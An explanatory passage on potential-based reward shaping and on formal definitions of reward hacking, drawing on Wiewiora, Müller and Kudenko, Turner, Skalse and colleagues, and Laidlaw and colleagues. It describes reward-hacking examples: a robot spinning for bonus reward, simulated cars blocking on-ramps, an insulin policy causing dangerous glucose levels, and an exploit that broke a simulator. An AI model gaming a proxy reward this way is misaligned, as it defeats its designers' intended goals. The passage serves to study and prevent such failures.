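In tabular Q-learning, the program keeps one estimate, Q(s, a), for each state and action. After taking action a in state s, receiving a reward r and arriving in s′, it moves Q(s, a) a fraction of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′). Wiewiora compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that doesn't, but whose initial estimates for each state s are higher by Φ(s). The table shows two steps of both learners for the parcel robot, with a potential of 5, γ = 0.9 and estimates that move halfway to their targets.

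| Action tried | With shaping, estimates start at 0 | Without shaping, estimates start at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Spin | Target −0.5, estimate falls to −0.25 | Target 4.5, estimate falls to 4.75 |
| Deliver | Target 5, estimate rises to 2.5 | Target 10, estimate rises to 7.5 |

Each estimate changes by the same amount in both columns, so the gap between the columns stays at 5. Wiewiora proves by induction that this continues as long as both learners have the same experiences. The quantity γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) enters one learner's update through the reward and the other's through the starting estimates. Adding 5 to the estimate for every action doesn't change which action has the highest estimate. The two learners therefore also behave identically if they choose actions by the differences between estimates, as almost all learners do.

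The potential thus acts as a first guess that experience gradually corrects, but a bad first guess can slow learning considerably. Suppose a robot without shaping always takes the action with the highest estimate, and tries dropping the parcel first. If all its estimates start at 3, dropping turns out to be worth 4, and the robot never tries anything else. If they start at 12, dropping turns out to be worth less than estimated, and the robot tries the other actions until it settles on delivery. By Wiewiora's result, shaping with potentials of 3 and 12 has the same respective effects, although delivery is the best policy with either. Practical algorithms sometimes act at random, so the robot would eventually discover that delivery is better. Even so, Wiewiora notes that a learner whose estimates start too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal.

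The equivalence holds only for a fixed potential, because no set of starting values can reproduce the effect of a potential that changes during training. It also requires the agent to store its value estimates in separate table entries. In a neural network, an update for one state alters the estimates for others, including states the agent has never visited, so their starting values may have changed before the agent reaches them.

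Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, studied how much the starting value estimates matter. When all estimates start equal, trying a step raises its estimate only if the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ) times the starting value. With γ at 0.95 and a starting value of 1, the shaped reward must exceed 0.05. Adding a constant to the potential of every state except the end state changes the reward by the same amount for every step that doesn't reach the end state. A designer can use this constant to put good steps above the threshold and bad ones below it without changing the best policy.

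One experiment used a grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and a potential based on the distance to it, which is a perfect guide. For each starting value (−1, 0 and 1), only the constant that matched it led to the best policy within 250,000 steps. With the other constants the agent made no progress, although the same policy was optimal in every case.

When every step gave a reward of −1 instead, the matching constant for a starting value of 0 was −20. Ending the episode then earned a shaping reward of about 20, because the end state's potential is zero. The agent received this reward both at the goal and wherever the time limit ended an episode. In some runs the agent learned very quickly, while in others it kept returning to a square where an earlier episode had stopped.

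The constant also mattered when Müller and Kudenko used neural networks. In Mountain Car, only two of the constants they tried let the agent solve the task reliably. In Cart Pole, where the agent has to balance a pole on a moving cart, every constant with the wrong sign left it barely able to do so.

A potential can also favor the wrong states. In one experiment in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, a simulated robot arm learned to open a door with a potential trained on pairs of images, labeled by which was closer to success. When the experimenters made every label wrong, the arm did worse early in training than an arm without shaping. It still learned to earn the task reward and eventually did better than the unshaped arm, perhaps because the potential made it explore more. When they instead added a learned reward of this kind directly to the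 task reward, without the potential-based form, it interfered with learning on three other tasks. The theorem's guarantee has practical value here, since mistakes in the potential mainly slow learning. The delay can be long, however, and Bahrpeyma cites work by Gupta and colleagues in which potential-based shaping substantially worsened performance in some settings.

If the potential changes during training, a batch of stored steps contains shaping rewards from many versions of it. Bahrpeyma points out that the network's learning target then keeps changing, even if the program has recorded every reward correctly. If the potential comes from the network's own value estimates, every update to those estimates also changes the rewards the network learns from.

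Bahrpeyma also lists reward normalisation, which often means dividing rewards by their recent spread, among the components that can affect the guarantees. Dividing every reward by the same positive number preserves the ranking of policies but can make that ranking much harder to learn. Suppose the parcel robot's potential is 1,000. Delivering then earns −990, dropping earns −996 and spinning earns −100. If the three actions are equally common, the standard deviation is about 420, and dividing by it shrinks the gap between delivering and dropping from 6 to 0.014. A network whose estimates are off by a few hundredths will often rank those two actions in the wrong order.

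### Does a trained agent aim at reward?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objects more generally to reasoning from the best policy. In a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, he argued that reward affects an agent during training by strengthening whatever produced the rewarded actions. Nothing about this ensures that the trained agent pursues reward or has any notion of it. So even if endless spinning provably has the highest shaped return, the robot may not spin. With a bonus of 1.2, a robot that already delivers every time and never tries anything else earns 10 on every run. It never receives the bonus, so the bonus can't change what it does.

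But the test doesn't depend on what the agent aims at. It can be read as a claim about which behaviour training makes more likely. Suppose the same robot occasionally spins by accident. With a bonus of 1.2, spinning once and then delivering earns 10.2 instead of 10, so training makes spinning more likely. With a bonus of 0.9, it earns 9.9, so training makes spinning less likely. The robot needs no concept of reward in either case. Skalse and colleagues similarly define optimising as a search that tends towards policies with higher proxy reward, whether or not it reaches the best one.

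Turner's argument still limits what the test can predict, because rewarding the right behaviour may not be enough to produce it. In an earlier version of Osei's experiment, new experience gradually overwrote the honest demonstrations in the program's memory. Deliveries then fell back towards the level seen without a penalty, even though the penalty still made covering dirt a net loss of reward.

A bad optimum can stay out of reach for the same reason, but a designer who counts on this depends on the search staying weak, and algorithms improve. Skalse and colleagues cite a case in which a stronger algorithm found a way for the simulated HalfCheetah robot to cartwheel that earned so much more reward than any earlier behaviour that it broke the simulator.

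### Definitions that start from the true reward

Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". One reason is that it treats the proxy and true rewards symmetrically. A robot trained to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change instead, which would earn a low proxy reward and a very high true reward. The existence of this policy makes the two rewards hackable, even though training on dishes will hardly ever find it. Skalse and colleagues suggest counting only reversals in which the true returns differ by more than a threshold ε. If ε is 1, a reversal that lowers the parcel robot's true return by 0.015 no longer counts, but a switch from dropping to endless spinning, which lowers it by 4, still does.

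*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, which represents the behaviour the designer had in mind when choosing the proxy. The proxy must correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions the base policy visits. This excludes rewards that were never reasonable stand-ins, such as the true reward multiplied by −1. Reward hacking occurs if training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the base policy. The proxy itself is hackable if one of its optimal policies has a lower true return than the base policy.

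In one of their examples, a few self-driving cars share a simulated road with human drivers. The base policy imitates human driving, the true reward is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. Among human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But the cars trained to maximize average speed blocked the on-ramps, which kept the motorway fast and left other drivers waiting indefinitely.

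Suppose the parcel robot's base policy chooses among delivering, dropping and spinning with equal probability at each step. With a bonus of 0.5 per spin, the shaped reward has a correlation of 0.999 with the task reward over the base policy's visits. (As in Laidlaw and colleagues' formulas, the correlation includes the time after the episode ends, when every reward is zero.) The best policy under the shaped reward is to deliver, which earns 10 on the task, compared with about 6.7 for the base policy, so the shaped reward isn't hackable in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense. It is hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, because endless spinning now earns 5, more than the 4 for dropping.

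The table adds three cases. The true reward is the task reward in the first two rows and includes a penalty of 7 for a broken vase in the other two.

| Case | Added term changes the best policy? | Hackable pair? | Hackable relative to the random base policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spin bonus of 0.5 | No | Yes | No |
| Spin bonus of 1.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vase ignored, nothing added | No | Yes | Yes |
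| Vase penalty of 7 | Yes | No | No |

Both definitions handle the vase correctly, because they use the true reward. For the same reason, a designer who doesn't know about the vase can't apply either of them.

The correlation alone is a poor warning. When the bonus rises from 0.5 to 1.2, the correlation falls only from 0.999 to 0.994, while the best policy's task return falls from 10 to 0. The correlation stays high because the base policy rarely spins more than once or twice in a run, so the bonus has little effect on that policy's rewards.

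Laidlaw and colleagues therefore combine the correlation, r, with a measure of how far a policy has moved from the base policy. They prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ]

where each gain is the improvement over the base policy, divided by the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy. To compute χ² (chi-squared), we divide the policy's share of visits to each state and action by the base policy's share, average this ratio over the policy's own visits, and subtract 1. Endless spinning puts all its visits on an action that accounts for 1/21 of the base policy's, so its χ² is 20.

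One way to use the bound is to train on the proxy return minus a penalty proportional to √χ². With a bonus of 1.2, the penalty lowers the proxy return from 12 to about 0.6 for endless spinning, and from 10 to about 9 for delivering at once. The best policy under the penalised objective delivers with probability 0.6 at each step and otherwise spins. Its task return is about 9.4, compared with 6.7 for the base policy.

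The usual penalty for leaving a reference language model compares the probabilities of actions instead of how often each state is visited. The two comparisons are equivalent for a model that gives single responses, but over many steps a small change in actions can lead to quite different states. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, where the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin, repeated slightly smaller doses led to dangerous glucose levels. The base policy's true return was −73 (in thousands), and training on the proxy alone lowered it to −599. The usual kind of penalty at best kept it at −73, while the χ² penalty on visits raised it to −48. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty using the true return, which a designer wouldn't normally have.

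The choice of base policy can also change whether the definition counts a result as reward hacking. Suppose that under the designer's base policy the robot always drops the parcel halfway, and that the bonus is 0.5 per spin. The robot never spins under this policy, so over its visits the shaped reward and the task reward are identical and their correlation is 1. The shaped reward isn't hackable, since its best policy still delivers. But if the robot learns to spin before it learns to deliver, and training stops there, the task return falls from 4 to 0 and the same definition counts this as reward hacking.
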